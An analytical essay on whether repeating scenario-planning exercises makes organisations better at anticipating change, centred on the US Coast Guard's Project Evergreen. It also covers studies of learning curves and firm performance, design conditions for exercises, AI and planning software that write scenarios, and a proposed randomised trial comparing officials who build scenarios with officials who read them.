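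## Does repeating scenario exercises for years make an organisation better at anticipating?

Most of the exercises tested so far took place only once. An organisation that repeated them for years might improve with practice. It can also store what it learns in planning rules, archives and habits that staff pass on to newcomers. If it has become better at anticipating, it should notice important changes earlier than it used to, including on subjects its exercises did not cover, and act on them whoever is in charge.

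The US Coast Guard, a military service with eleven missions ranging from rescue at sea to drug enforcement, has run scenario exercises since 1998. The programme is now called Project Evergreen. The Coast Guard had traditionally rewarded people for reacting well to emergencies, and the programme's founders wanted them to anticipate as well.

### One cycle, step by step

Each cycle of the U.S. Coast Guard's Evergreen process lasts four years, to match the term of the commandant, who heads the service. The Coast Guard described the process in a handbook (U.S. Coast Guard, 2013) at the end of Evergreen III, which began in 2009.

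In the first year, a core team of 12 to 20 people, including officers, enlisted personnel, civilians and consultants, interviews experts and studies trends. In one exercise, participants predict where a trend such as energy prices will be in 15 years, then imagine what could speed it up or derail it. Sometimes the same event would speed up one trend and derail another, which shows the group how the two are connected.

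The team then reduces its research to a few large uncertainties outside the service's control. In Evergreen III these were the US economy (strong or weak), disruptions (traditional or novel), the federal government's role (substantial or limited) and movement around the world (fluid or hindered). Four uncertainties with two values each give

2⁴ = 16

possible worlds, from which the service's leaders chose five. One of them, "Dude, Where's My Sovereignty?", combined a weak economy, novel disruptions, a limited federal government and fluid movement. The core team wrote up each world in about 25 pages.

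In the second year, mid-grade and senior staff attend separate workshops. About 130 people took part across these workshops in 2011. Each group designs the perfect Coast Guard for one scenario, ignoring how the Coast Guard is currently set up. In earlier cycles, the groups also wrote strategies for their own scenario and tested them against the others. The core team kept the strategies that were useful, or at least harmless, in every scenario. In Evergreen III, the workshops instead produced 32 "strategic needs", such as being able to carry out missions underwater, and left the solutions to the offices responsible.

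The last two years are mainly for using the results. Staff hold workshops of a day or two on narrower questions, such as the future of the Caribbean or the role of reservists, and write the final reports. The next cycle then starts afresh.

### What the scenarios caught before September 11

The first cycle, Long View, produced five scenarios set in 2020 and developed the concept of maritime domain awareness, which means gathering and sharing information about what is happening at sea. The Coast Guard adopted the concept as a strategy two years before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and it later became central to the service's work.

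In 2002 a team reviewed Long View in light of the attacks. It found that several scenarios had described serious terrorist threats on American soil, and concluded that the service would have been better prepared if it had implemented the strategies decisively.

A set of varied scenarios is likely to contain something that resembles a later event, however. Suppose each of five scenarios has a one in three chance of including a particular danger, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them includes it is

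1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.87.

The reviewers were also judging the scenarios with hindsight. They did note as a weakness that no scenario centred on an extended period of terrorism, so participants had treated the subject "somewhat academically". The idea of sharing information more widely had come from a national security commission, so Long View deserves credit for developing a good idea early, but not for inventing it.

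A better test of repetition would compare how well earlier and later cycles anticipated events. Independent judges could read the scenarios without knowing which cycle they came from, and check them against a mixed list of events that happened and plausible events that did not. If the service had improved, its later scenarios would better distinguish the events that happened from those that did not.

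### A structure for thinking about the future

The most favourable outside study is in Scoblic's Harvard dissertation, *Learning from the Future* (2020), which argues that uncertainty is hardest to manage when people have no comparable past case to learn from. Imagined futures can then serve as what Herman Kahn called "ersatz experience", and considering several of them makes people less likely to settle on one explanation too early. If this is right, an organisation that repeats the exercise should accumulate such experience.

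Scoblic's qualitative study of Evergreen found that it helped the Coast Guard both develop long-term strategy and act in the present. Management researchers usually expect a trade-off between these aims, because time and money spent exploring new possibilities can't be spent on existing work. He thinks Evergreen eased this conflict by changing how people thought about time, so that they considered the distant future when making today's decisions. He also concluded that the repeated exercises gave leaders a structure for thinking about the future, which led them to think about it more. Even sceptics saw some value in the exercises, which cost little.

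A habit of asking what else could happen would be useful on almost any problem, so this finding is closer to evidence of anticipatory capacity than most results from single workshops. But thinking about the future more often doesn't necessarily improve the thinking, and imagined experience provides no feedback from real events.

A study of one service also cannot show how its leaders would have changed without Evergreen. In these years the Coast Guard dealt with the September 11 attacks, a move to a new department and Hurricane Katrina. According to its own handbook, the strain of constantly reacting to such events made the service more receptive to long-term thinking.

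It is just as hard to tell how much Evergreen influenced particular actions. In 2012 the Coast Guard set up a team to plan its underwater work and cited one of Evergreen's strategic needs as the reason. Evergreen II had recommended developing underwater missions in 2008, two years before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill showed how little the government could do in deep water. But the Coast Guard had been working on underwater port security since 2002 and had seized a partly submerged drug-smuggling vessel in 2006. Evergreen may have kept this existing interest on the agenda and broadened it.

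### Strategies that were "dead on arrival"

Dufresne and Thomas (2014) write in *Project Evergreen's Long-Range Strategic Planning* that feeding polished strategy statements into the organisation failed more often than it succeeded. Dufresne was Evergreen III's project officer and Thomas was a founding partner of the consulting firm that supported it, so neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate its failures.

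According to the handbook, busy offices saw the strategies as extra work, and efforts to implement them were often "dead on arrival". The people best placed to solve a problem had often not been at the workshop. Most strategies also involved several programmes at once and were too general for budget discussions about narrow technical matters. A senior officer quoted in the handbook admitted that, in an earlier cycle, the service "didn't quite have the courage" to follow its own judgement.

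Dufresne and Thomas report that many senior leaders now value Evergreen more for teaching people to think strategically than for producing strategies. They say that hundreds of participants learned to do so, but offer no test of this. The change of priority is convenient, because it is much harder to see whether an office's staff think better than whether the office has carried out a strategy.

RAND's *Developing New Future Scenarios for the U.S. Coast Guard's Evergreen Strategic Foresight* (2020) proposed a new way to build the scenarios. It also found that the service's planning generally lacked "obvious connections" to systematic foresight, as quoted in CNAS's *The Coast Guard* (2022). No document that fed into the budget had a strong link to Evergreen's work, and general worries about the distant future did not usually lead to specific actions.

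In the CNAS paper, which is harsher, retired Coast Guard commander James Valentine checked eight of the service's strategy documents for 15 signs of strategic thinking, such as whether they linked the past, present and future. None had more than three, while the Marine Corps' planning guidance had all 15. Of the 298 tasks in the Coast Guard documents, 194 (65 percent) were about how to use existing resources, compared with 5 percent of the tasks in the Marine Corps document.

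The contrast probably exaggerates the Coast Guard's weakness. Valentine chose the Marine Corps because it had recently changed itself radically, so its guidance was an unusually demanding standard. He scored the documents himself, and a dull document does not prove that its writers cannot think ahead. He also interviewed six current and retired officers, too few to represent a service of this size. One complained of "a tyranny of the now" and another called the service's strategies "roads to nowhere".

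His evidence about actual problems is stronger. Government Executive's *Federal Foresight Community of Interest Turns Five* (2019) credits foresight with the Coast Guard's greater emphasis on Arctic missions from 2005. But government auditors found in 2016 that the service could not tell whether its Arctic actions were having results, according to CNAS. By 2018 it also had a construction backlog of $1.77 billion.

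Organisations don't need scenarios to anticipate that their buildings will wear out. If an organisation postpones repairs it knows it will need, imagining the future better will not help much. The obvious explanation for the delay is a lack of money, and Valentine argues that the budget stays small partly because the service cannot explain what it needs and why.

### Officers who learn and a service that stays the same

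Scoblic's findings and those of his critics conflict less than they appear to. He studied how people thought about the future, whereas RAND and Valentine mainly studied plans, budgets and strategy documents. Officers may have become better at anticipating while the organisation kept making decisions much as before.

Players in a Coast Guard strategy game described this gap themselves. *Paratus Futurum* (Ziegler, 2024) reports on the game, which RAND researchers developed for Evergreen. Four teams each received a different future and a limited supply of chips to divide among missions and regions. They played three to six turns, each representing four years, while warnings and plot twists upset their plans.

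Players often took risks that the Coast Guard had historically avoided. Some cut search and rescue, its best-known mission, to fund other priorities. They acknowledged that the real Coast Guard does not behave this way. They said it is rarely told explicitly to give a mission lower priority, and had instead taken its risks by neglecting maintenance and buildings. An officer could learn a great deal from such a game but have no authority to apply it in her job.

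Staff turnover widens the gap. Davenport, Ziegler and colleagues (2022), in *USCG Project Evergreen V*, report that active-duty personnel usually change posts every one to three years, which has made it hard for the service to retain knowledge about Evergreen. If officers stay two years, an idea from a 2011 workshop passes to a new officer in 2013 and another in 2015, and both may have missed the discussion where the group worked out the reasons for it. Before Evergreen V, the service had also made no deliberate effort to publicise the programme's products.

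The Coast Guard's handbook describes the same turnover as an advantage, because members of the core team take what they have learned to their next assignments. Similarly, if the transport official from the port exercise moves to the housing ministry, the government keeps her ability but the transport ministry loses it. How much the whole organisation gains depends on how many people take part. By 2013 more than 600 people had contributed to the Coast Guard's scenario work, some of them from outside the service. Even if all of them had still belonged to a service of about 50,000 active-duty and civilian staff, they would have made up only

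600 / 50,000 = 1.2 percent.

A small group can still matter if it includes future admirals, and many senior leaders had attended a workshop by the time of Evergreen II. But *Foresight in the Federal Government* (First Branch Forecast, 2020) notes that leadership turnover can weaken support for foresight in federal agencies. At Shell, as Schoemaker and Phadnis point out, scenario planning became established only after the company had trained people and redesigned its planning system.

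Scoblic also concluded that Evergreen led to action, which still conflicts with RAND's assessment. RAND looked for visible links between foresight and planning, and might have missed an officer who remembered a scenario while deciding where to station a ship. Dufresne and Thomas describe Evergreen as a "backdoor" contributor of this kind. But if such influence leaves no trace, researchers can't easily tell whether it exists. To test for it, they could compare decisions by former core-team members with those of officers of similar rank and experience, ideally those who applied for the team and narrowly missed selection.

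### Evergreen since 2022

Evergreen V ended in November 2022 with a report that drew on four years of work and contributions from more than 300 people. Since then, the programme has relied more on the game. Many players told the researchers that people should be introduced to this kind of thinking much earlier in their careers. By spring 2025, according to Proceedings of the MSSC (2025), the service was using the game, with updated scenarios, in courses for mid-grade officers and senior enlisted leaders. Teaching it in regular courses is a sensible response to turnover, since each course brings in new people.

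Ziegler reports that the game helps players shift their attention from short planning cycles to the service's long-term direction, and senior leaders said it affected how they thought about the service's capabilities. The game's developers drew this evidence from their own notes and players' comments, and they report no test of whether the change lasted.

In the second year of games, players had to carry out the Coast Guard's real 2022 strategy and learned partway through which future they were in. They made very different decisions and used the strategy to justify all of them. This would help to explain RAND's earlier finding, because a strategy that can justify almost any decision will not turn foresight into a specific decision.

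In 2024 more than 120 experts took part in workshops on space, Antarctica, the seabed, and "gray zone" competition (hostile acts short of war). RAND published its gray-zone analysis in April 2025, in *Preparing the U.S. Coast Guard for Future Gray-Zone Competition*, and a report on space followed in May.

According to *How the Coast Guard is planning for the 2040s and beyond* (Shapiro, 2025), Evergreen's staff were to start turning the studies into operational concepts in October 2025, as part of Force Design 2028, the service's reorganisation plan. More games and reports were planned before Evergreen VII, which will look at the 2050s, begins in October 2027. On this timetable, 2026 was a year for applying results rather than writing new scenarios.

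The link to Force Design 2028 directly addresses RAND's criticism. It also makes the programme easier to judge, because outsiders will be able to check whether equipment, staffing and budgets change in ways the service had not already planned. But a closer link between scenarios and budgets would show that the organisation had become better at using foresight, not necessarily that its foresight had improved.

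### Whether practice makes scenario planning quicker

Ramirez, Bhatti and Tapinose (2019) surveyed people who run scenario projects in many organisations to find out whether repeating the process saves time. In *Exploring How Experience and Learning Curves Decrease the Time Invested in Scenario*, they contacted 575 graduates of an executive course on scenario planning and analysed 128 of their later projects.

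The learning curve comes from manufacturing, where it describes how the time needed to make something falls with experience. On an 80 percent curve, the time falls by a fifth each time experience doubles. If the first scenario project took 100 hours, the second would take 80 and the fourth 64.

Ramirez and colleagues could not confirm that treating scenario planning as a repeated process, instead of a one-off exercise, reduced the time people spent on it. However, people spent less time if they or their organisations had more experience with scenarios. The researchers suggest that this experience may matter so much that further repetition adds little, or that learning curves apply less well to scenario planning than to factories.

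Graduates also spent less time than they had planned on 62 projects, about as much as planned on 61, and more on only five. They may have worked efficiently, but projects they rated lower in quality also tended to take less time. The researchers acknowledge that some projects may have been short because important people in the organisation never engaged with them.

The survey relied on graduates' own reports, and only 28 percent of those contacted gave usable answers. Most respondents had led the projects, so the results reflect facilitators more than the executives they worked with. The main limitation is that the survey measured time, so even if the proposition had held, it would have shown only that organisations can learn to do scenario planning faster. That would make frequent practice easier, but an organisation can get faster at an exercise without learning anything from it.

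The same doubt applies to the Coast Guard's record. Over successive cycles, it shortened some workshops, replaced strategies with needs and involved more kinds of people. It clearly learned a lot about running Evergreen, but that is a different skill from noticing change at sea.

### Companies that use foresight and earn more

Unlike the Coast Guard, companies can be judged by their financial results. In a review for the European Environment Agency, Lempert and colleagues found only one empirical study that directly assessed how scenario use relates to an organisation's performance. In that study, Phelps and colleagues (2001) found that scenario use was associated with higher profits and returns on capital in two British industries, water supply and IT consulting.

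NDU Press (2019), the publisher of the US National Defense University, cites a study that followed large European firms over time, apparently Rohrbeck and Kum (2018). Firms that included foresight in their strategic planning made significant gains in profit and market value. NDU Press treats this as showing that foresight improves financial performance.

Higher profits may instead have led companies to invest in foresight, a problem called reverse causation. A company with money to spare can afford a scenario team, while a struggling one may cut its team before other spending. Measuring foresight first and profits several years later reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a company that was well managed at the start would probably both invest in foresight and do well later. A more convincing study would compare how profits changed at companies after they adopted foresight with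 how they changed at similar companies that did not.

Survivorship bias can also mislead researchers if their data leave out companies that failed. Suppose foresight encourages firms to take large risks. Of 100 firms that use it, 50 gain €20 million each, while the other 50 lose €20 million each and go bankrupt. Another 100 firms don't use foresight, avoid large risks and gain €8 million each. Data on surviving firms would show foresight users gaining €12 million more on average than the others, although the full group of 100 foresight users made no net gain.

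| | Firms with foresight | Firms without foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain, survivors only | €20 million | €8 million |
| Average gain, all firms | €0 | €8 million |

A researcher who studied only the survivors would recommend foresight, although in this example it made the average firm worse off. Researchers can avoid this error by following firms from the start and keeping track of those that fail or are taken over.

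Even if scenario work does raise profits, that wouldn't show that it improves anticipation. It might instead get departments to talk to one another, or produce a single good tip about a market. Profit is an especially poor measure of anticipation in an industry such as water supply, where regulators strongly influence what companies can charge.

### Public bodies, which have no profits to compare

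Few of the 52 studies in the European Environment Agency's 2009 review measured what scenarios had achieved. Most of those that did found scenarios useful, but Lempert and colleagues, who wrote the review, concluded that there was little compelling evidence for the large benefits people often claim. The review predates most of the experiments described earlier, but those experiments have not produced clear evidence about years of repeated use either.

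According to the review, experience may also help a government less than a company. Environmental policy involves many ministries, agencies and interest groups, so it can be hard to say who the client for a set of scenarios is. Each department deals with its own part of a problem, and scenarios cannot fix a political system that rewards short-term results. Officials might therefore become more skilled with practice while nobody has both the authority and the incentive to act on what they foresee.

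The Coast Guard has an advantage here because its commandant is an obvious client. But players of its game noticed that homeland security and national defence make conflicting demands on the service. The Coast Guard also depends on Congress for money.

Organisations that repeat scenario exercises can also keep missing the same things. Lempert and colleagues describe a review of 20 scenario studies of American national security, done for the same commission whose ideas Long View had borrowed. All 20 tended to project the concerns of their time into the future and rarely explored other developments that could produce startling changes. In an analysis of 22 scenario exercises from various fields, none of those built on formal models included a surprise.

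Evergreen starts each cycle with a clean slate to guard against this. Yet the consulting firm that helped write the first scenarios in 1998 was still supporting the programme in 2013, and the service's leaders must approve each new set. Both arrangements help the service build on its experience, but they may also carry old assumptions from one cycle to the next.

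## Which design choices help an exercise build lasting ability?

An organiser who wants officials to get better at anticipating has to decide what they will do during the exercise and what will follow it. Researchers and consultants have proposed at least six conditions for building this ability. The table grades the best support for each as an experiment, a field study or practitioners' experience. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of an exercise. A field study follows real courses or organisations. Practitioners' experience is what people who run exercises report from their own work.

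| Condition | Best support | What the support covers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants build the scenarios | Field study | Futures literacy of students who practised a method, compared with students who only studied theory |
| Participants compare several futures | Experiments, with mixed results | Judgements and forecasts made straight afterwards |
| Participants write down probabilities that add up | Experiment, as one part of a lesson | Forecasting accuracy over about nine months |
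| Scenarios lead to dated forecasts and warning signs | Practitioners' experience | Monitoring in a few organisations |
| The organisation repeats the exercise | Field study | Leaders' habit of thinking about the future |
| The exercise feeds real decisions | Field study and practitioners' experience | Whether organisations used the results |

None of these studies isolated one condition and then tested people on an unfamiliar problem months later, so the grades are only a guide to what is worth trying first.

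### Building scenarios instead of reading them

People who write a scenario have to find the causes, decide which ones matter and check that the events fit together. They will have to do the same on their next problem, whereas readers only practise following someone else's reasoning.

Finished scenarios can also fail simply because managers don't know what to do with them. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe this happening to most operational managers at an American water utility, where the planning team had written varied scenarios about supply and demand. Ten years later, when somebody proposed another scenario exercise to support the utility's goal of carbon neutrality, few people were interested.

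It also matters who writes the scenarios. At an American transport company, senior managers had lively discussions while writing scenarios about electric trucks, but were reluctant to present the results to top executives. One engineer explained that the team was trained to argue from evidence, and that the scenarios might look like fiction. The managers may have learned a good deal, but the top executives had not helped write the scenarios.

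People who build their own scenarios also need someone to challenge them. NASA leaders replaced an outside team's scenarios with their own, and many of these leaders considered commercial human spaceflight unrealistic. Chermack and colleagues recommend including people who question assumptions, whom Wack called "remarkable people". This advice rests on case studies and practitioners' experience. If an outsider supplies all the unusual ideas, participants may come to depend on that person as much as readers depend on an author.

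### Comparing futures to test a plan

People who see a single story about the future tend to plan for it. With several, they can ask which plans would work in most of the stories and which early signs would distinguish one story from another. They can ask the same questions about any other subject.

Around 2011 the chemical producer Alchemy used four scenarios to plan its supply chain in Asia and the Pacific. Managers from 18 business units checked the existing strategy against each scenario and prioritized projects that could succeed in several. By mid-2014, according to Schoemaker and Phadnis, the projects that suited most scenarios had advanced smoothly, and the company was suspending those that suited only one.

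About three years later, the comparison apparently still guided decisions. But the managers were following priorities from the original exercise, so this doesn't show that they had become better at anticipating. Projects that suit most futures may also be the least controversial, and so the easiest to carry out.

Experiments are less encouraging. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting research, calls the benefits of scenarios for people's forecasts "only circumstantial" and recommends studying when they help. But in many of these experiments people used scenarios to predict a number, while Alchemy's managers used them to test plans. Until someone compares the two uses, organisers would probably do better to ask participants to test a decision against every future than to ask which future is most likely.

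### Probabilities that have to add up

Writing down a probability commits a participant to a forecast she can later check. She can also add up her probabilities to see whether vivid details have inflated them. The Good Judgment Project taught its forecasters to do this, but it taught other principles in the same lesson, so nobody knows how much this one contributed.

If organisers correct the total by shrinking every probability in proportion, most of the inflation can remain. Under a stricter rule, the transport official would return to her original estimate for a port closure unless she could name a fact or cause she had overlooked. For example, if she had never considered that a sunken ship could block the entrance, she could keep part of the increase. She would have to separate what she had learned from what she had only pictured, and she could apply the rule to any subject. This rule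 is an inference from the experiments on inflated probabilities, which did not test it.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review forecasts of when AI will do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They advise planners to concentrate on futures that are plausible, consequential and demanding instead of debating precise probabilities. Governments, for example, prepare for a crisis over Taiwan even if they consider one unlikely.

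An exercise can choose futures for their consequences and ask for probabilities afterwards. An official who kept only the likely futures would drop the rare disasters, but she still needs a rough probability for each future to decide how much to spend on it.

### Forecasts and warning signs with dates

Short-term forecasts provide feedback that stories about distant decades cannot. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2021, first published in 2020), Scoblic and Tetlock argue that policymakers who had both stories and forecasts would see a range of conceivable futures and get regular updates on which one was becoming more likely.

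Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman (2026), in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, turn the idea into a procedure. The authors work at RAND and at Metaculus, a forecasting platform. For the shortage of train drivers, it might go as follows:

1. Officials agree on the question, the period it covers and who will use the answer.
2. They write several scenarios and break each one into driving forces and signals. A new virus could be a driving force, and rising sick leave in neighbouring countries a signal.
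3. They turn the signals into questions with definite answers, such as whether more than 8 percent of drivers will be off sick in any week before 31 March.
4. Forecasters put probabilities on the questions. The officials feed these back into the scenarios, and look at the scenarios again when an answer surprises them.
5. They brief decision-makers in time for the next planning round, and repeat the process.

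The procedure keeps only questions with enough "value of information", which means their answers could help someone make a better decision. In the port example, the rail link pays for itself if the annual chance of a long closure is above 5 percent. If the official believes the chance is 3 percent, a question is worth asking if the answer could raise her estimate to 8 percent, but worth little for this decision if it could only move her estimate to 2 or 4 percent.

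Tracking warning signs can also teach people where to look. Every quarter, 15 experts at the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the American armed forces with goods other than weapons, rated about 100 signals, then discussed the 20 to 30 most relevant with managers. Schoemaker and Phadnis report that the agency used this "strategic radar" to spot a slowdown in companies' use of radio tags for tracking goods and adjusted its plans sooner as a result.

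It is hard to judge that success without knowing how many false alarms there were. If an agency follows 25 signals, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm in any quarter, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.72.

Staff should record every alarm, including false alarms. People can also explain away a real warning sign. On 7 December 1941 the captain of an American submarine heard explosions ashore and guessed that workers were blasting a new road from Pearl Harbor.

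Planners can decide in advance what evidence would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues suggest that anyone who assumes advanced AI is far away should reconsider if AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own. The wording of such triggers matters. In a survey they cite, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. The 2047 estimate was also 13 years earlier than the one from a survey conducted a year before, so scenarios based on the old figure would soon have been out of date.

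They also recommend conditional questions, such as how likely a freight shortage would be with the rail link and without it. These are more useful for decisions than ordinary forecasts, but they provide less feedback, because if the ministry builds the link, nobody will find out what would have happened without it.

Support for combining scenarios with forecasts comes mostly from people with a stake in forecasting. Good Judgment's web page *A Better Crystal Ball*, for instance, presents Scoblic and Tetlock's article alongside the company's own forecasting services. The Good Judgment Project tested forecasting without long-range stories, and its untrained forecasters were no better than newcomers after a season of scored practice. Organisers should therefore probably teach a method as well as score forecasts.

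### Repeating the exercise with less help

Repeating an exercise lets participants try the method again, and a gap between sessions makes them recall it for themselves. Practitioners tend to favour repetition. Baškarada, Shrimpton and Ng (2016), in *Learning through foresight*, concluded from the views of 13 foresight practitioners that organisations learn best when foresight is continuous, top managers are committed and responsibilities are clear.

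A ministry that runs the same port exercise every year may mainly teach its staff about ports. To help them anticipate other problems, it should change the subject each time and gradually reduce the guidance it gives. Participants could get a full list of prompts at the first session, half the list at the second, and none at the third. This approach follows from research on how teachers support learners, but it would need testing with scenarios.

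### Connecting the exercise to decisions

A real decision gives participants a reason to think hard, and they may later see where their reasoning led. Schoemaker and Phadnis argue that scenario planning seldom lasts on its own. They recommend five other practices: flexible strategies, monitoring of the outside world, an organisation that can change course quickly, sound decision-making and strong leadership. For example, a company unsure about demand might build a factory in stages and watch for signs that it should start the next one.

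Their evidence is mainly cases they know first-hand, and Schoemaker founded a company that specialises in scenario planning. The cases also concern whether organisations use scenarios, not whether the people in those organisations become better at anticipating.

Giving officials good material is not enough. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* compares four ways to bring forecasts into foreign policy. The least disruptive is to offer officials a wide variety of forecasts and hope they look at them, without changing anything else. Sarma and colleagues write that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because forecasts don't show how decision-makers' own choices would change the outcome.

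### When the scenarios offer no way out

A decision can matter so much to people that they avoid thinking about it. Hodgkinson and Wright (2002), in *Confronting strategic inertia in a top management team*, describe a scenario exercise that failed at a large company they call Beta Co. Interviews beforehand showed that its nine senior managers knew the main product was in danger but feared the alternatives, and that several thought the choice belonged to the board. The scenarios showed that new technology would eventually replace the product. None of the managers' strategies worked across the scenarios, so the company could only carry on as before.

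Hodgkinson and Wright explain the failure with a theory by the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann about how people respond when they see serious risks both in changing course and in staying put. Those who expect to find a better solution search carefully if they have time and panic if they don't. Those who see no hope of a better solution avoid the problem by postponing the decision, passing it to someone else or exaggerating the merits of what they already do. Hodgkinson and Wright conclude that Beta's managers had avoided the problem in this way, and that the chief executive had made it worse.

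*Scenario planning interventions in organizations* (Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2008) compares Beta with ABC Co., a Scottish whisky bottler whose exercise succeeded. ABC's managers initially wanted to bottle 25 percent more. After an outsider questioned their assumptions in the workshops, they realised that the flexibility they had been proud of was costing them money, because they were paying for their customers' last-minute orders and holding their suppliers' stock. About 18 months later, a director confirmed that ABC had gone on to manage the supply chain for its whole parent group.

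Researchers had asked both management teams the same seven questions before the exercises, and sorted the relevant remarks.

| Share of remarks | Beta Co. | ABC Co. |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the current strategy is a serious risk | 12% | 23% |
| Keeping the current strategy is not a serious risk | 0% | 40% |
| Changing the strategy is a serious risk | 10% | 0% |
| There is realistic hope of a better strategy | 0% | 10% |
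| There is no realistic hope of a better strategy | 16% | 1% |
| The speaker or company is postponing, passing on responsibility or exaggerating the strategy's merits | 33% | 13% |

Wright and colleagues suggest that consultants could use such interviews to judge "with reasonable confidence" whether a team is ready for scenarios. Two companies are too few to support that, and the researchers describe their study as building a theory, not testing one. ABC's 13 percent is only 11 of 84 remarks. About half of those described decisions as lying with the parent company, and the managers may have been right. A proper test would require interviewing dozens of teams, recording a prediction for each before its workshop, and comparing the predictions with the results.

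Beta may also have had no good option, so carrying on may not have been a failure of thinking. Both studies measured success largely by how the team dealt with its strategy, so a Beta manager who learned to think through possible futures would not have counted as a success.

The person at the top can still block change. In *Non-receptive organizational contexts and scenario planning interventions*, O'Keefe and Wright describe another failed exercise, in which a chief executive stuck to the existing strategy despite strong pressure to change.

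These cases suggest starting with a problem that doesn't threaten the participants' jobs. Once people know the method, they can apply it to a real decision, preferably one where they still have several options and enough time.

### Software that writes the scenarios

If participants learn by writing scenarios, software that writes the scenarios for them could remove the part of the exercise that teaches them. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), produced with the OECD, reports a survey of 167 foresight experts from 55 countries. Two-thirds used AI in their work, and 63 percent of those users used it to develop scenarios. The benefit they mentioned most often was saving time. According to the World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025), several experts warned of a "deskilling effect", in which practitioners hand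 their judgement over to algorithms.

The survey recorded opinions and did not measure skill. Respondents also complained that AI output was shallow and unreliable, but they were judging the models of mid-2025. Better models would make deskilling more likely, because people have less reason to write a scenario themselves when a machine can produce a good one. Language models have already drafted most of one serious study of the future, the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, while the researchers directed, checked and revised the text. Checking a draft also takes skill, but people who only check do not have to decide where to begin.

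Other software leaves more of the thinking to people. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) presents a program that uses automated planning instead of a language model. An analyst first specifies who the actors are, what they can do, what they want and which outcomes matter. The program then searches the chains of events that these rules allow, up to a chosen length, and returns one chain for each outcome it can reach. It does not rank the chains by likelihood, so it does not favour familiar futures.

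In one test, the researchers gave the program the state of relations between six countries on 1 January 2021. The six countries form 15 pairs, and since each pair can be at war or at peace, there are

2¹⁵ = 32,768

possible combinations. Within five events, the rules allowed eight combinations that included a war. Five of the pairs were at war in at least one of them, and three of those wars broke out by the start of 2026: Russia with Ukraine, Iran with Israel, and Iran with the United States. None of the other pairs fought.

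Five pairs picked at random from the 15 would include all three wars only about 2 percent of the time. But an informed person in 2021 would hardly have picked at random, and the researchers knew what had happened when they chose the countries. The program could also get the events leading to an outcome wrong. In its story of the war between Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine first asks Iran for support against Russia, so an official who used that as a warning sign would have been watching for the wrong thing.

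In a second test, on shipping, the program missed that European factories would stop production in January 2024 because ships were avoiding the Red Sea. That outcome needed more than five events.

Polyscene gives the practice to the analyst, who has to choose the important uncertainties and spell out what could cause what. This may be more demanding than a workshop, but officials who are given just the finished set of narratives only read them. Abdelwahed and colleagues did not test whether anyone learned from the process.

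Participants still get practice with either kind of software if they write their own futures before using it. The software can then give them immediate feedback by showing them causes they missed. A later test should let officials use their normal work tools. If these include AI, the test will measure how well officials direct and check it, which may be the ability their ministry needs.

### Turning a one-day briefing into practice

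Suppose a ministry holds a one-day briefing at which officials listen to three narratives about a port closure and ask questions. It could use the same day like this:

| Time | What the officials do |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | Alone, write down what they expect to happen to the port and the chance of a long closure |
| 9:30 | Read a fact sheet about the port |
| 10:00 | In groups of six, write three contrasting futures, with causes and the first service to fail in each |
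| 13:00 | With an outsider's help, find an assumption that all three share, and write a fourth future without it |
| 14:00 | Test the road and rail plans against all four futures |
| 15:00 | Write down new probabilities, make them add up, and justify any change since the morning |
| 16:00 | Choose warning signs and write five questions that will have answers within two months |

The officials receive their scores as the answers come in. The ministry promises to discuss their conclusions before settling the next transport budget. Six weeks later, the officials repeat the exercise in half a day, with fewer prompts, on a subject such as a failure of the ticketing system.

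### A trial of building against reading

The ministry could test whether building the futures matters by randomly assigning officials to build them or read them. Both groups would have the same hours, fact sheet, facilitators, probability questions and scoring, but the readers would study and discuss finished narratives at both sessions. Those narratives could come from officials in an earlier pilot, so that neither group works with more professional stories.

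Three months after the first day, each official would work alone for 90 minutes on the problem of illness among train drivers, with no prompts from the exercise. Two assessors who don't know which group she was in would score the range of futures she considered, her reasoning about causes, her warning signs and her first decision. Answers should be limited in length, because people tend to overrate long explanations.

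To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, the trial needs about

2 × (2.80 / 0.4)² = 98

officials in each group. If marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a difference of 4 points.

In practice, several things change this number. Officials who worked in the same group of six may give similar answers. With a correlation of 0.05 between them, the trial needs 1 + 5 × 0.05 = 1.25 times as many people. If a fifth of them miss the final test, the ministry has to recruit another 1.25 times as many. On the other hand, a short test on a different problem beforehand would let researchers allow for differences that already existed. If its marks have a correlation of 0.6 with the final ones, the trial needs only 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 times as many. With these figures the adjustments happen to cancel out:

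98 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 0.64 = 98.

Few ministries could spare 196 officials at once, but a civil service college could run the trial over several intakes.

An advantage of 0.4 standard deviations may be too much to expect, since the Good Judgment Project's scenario training improved forecasts by only about 0.2 compared with no training. If the two groups scored the same on average, the margin of error would be about ±0.28, so building could still have a modest advantage.

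If the officials who wrote their own futures did better than those who read narratives, organisers would have good evidence for having officials write their own. They still wouldn't know whether reading had helped a little, done nothing or done harm. To find out, the ministry would need a third group of about 98 officials who spent the same time on factual briefings.
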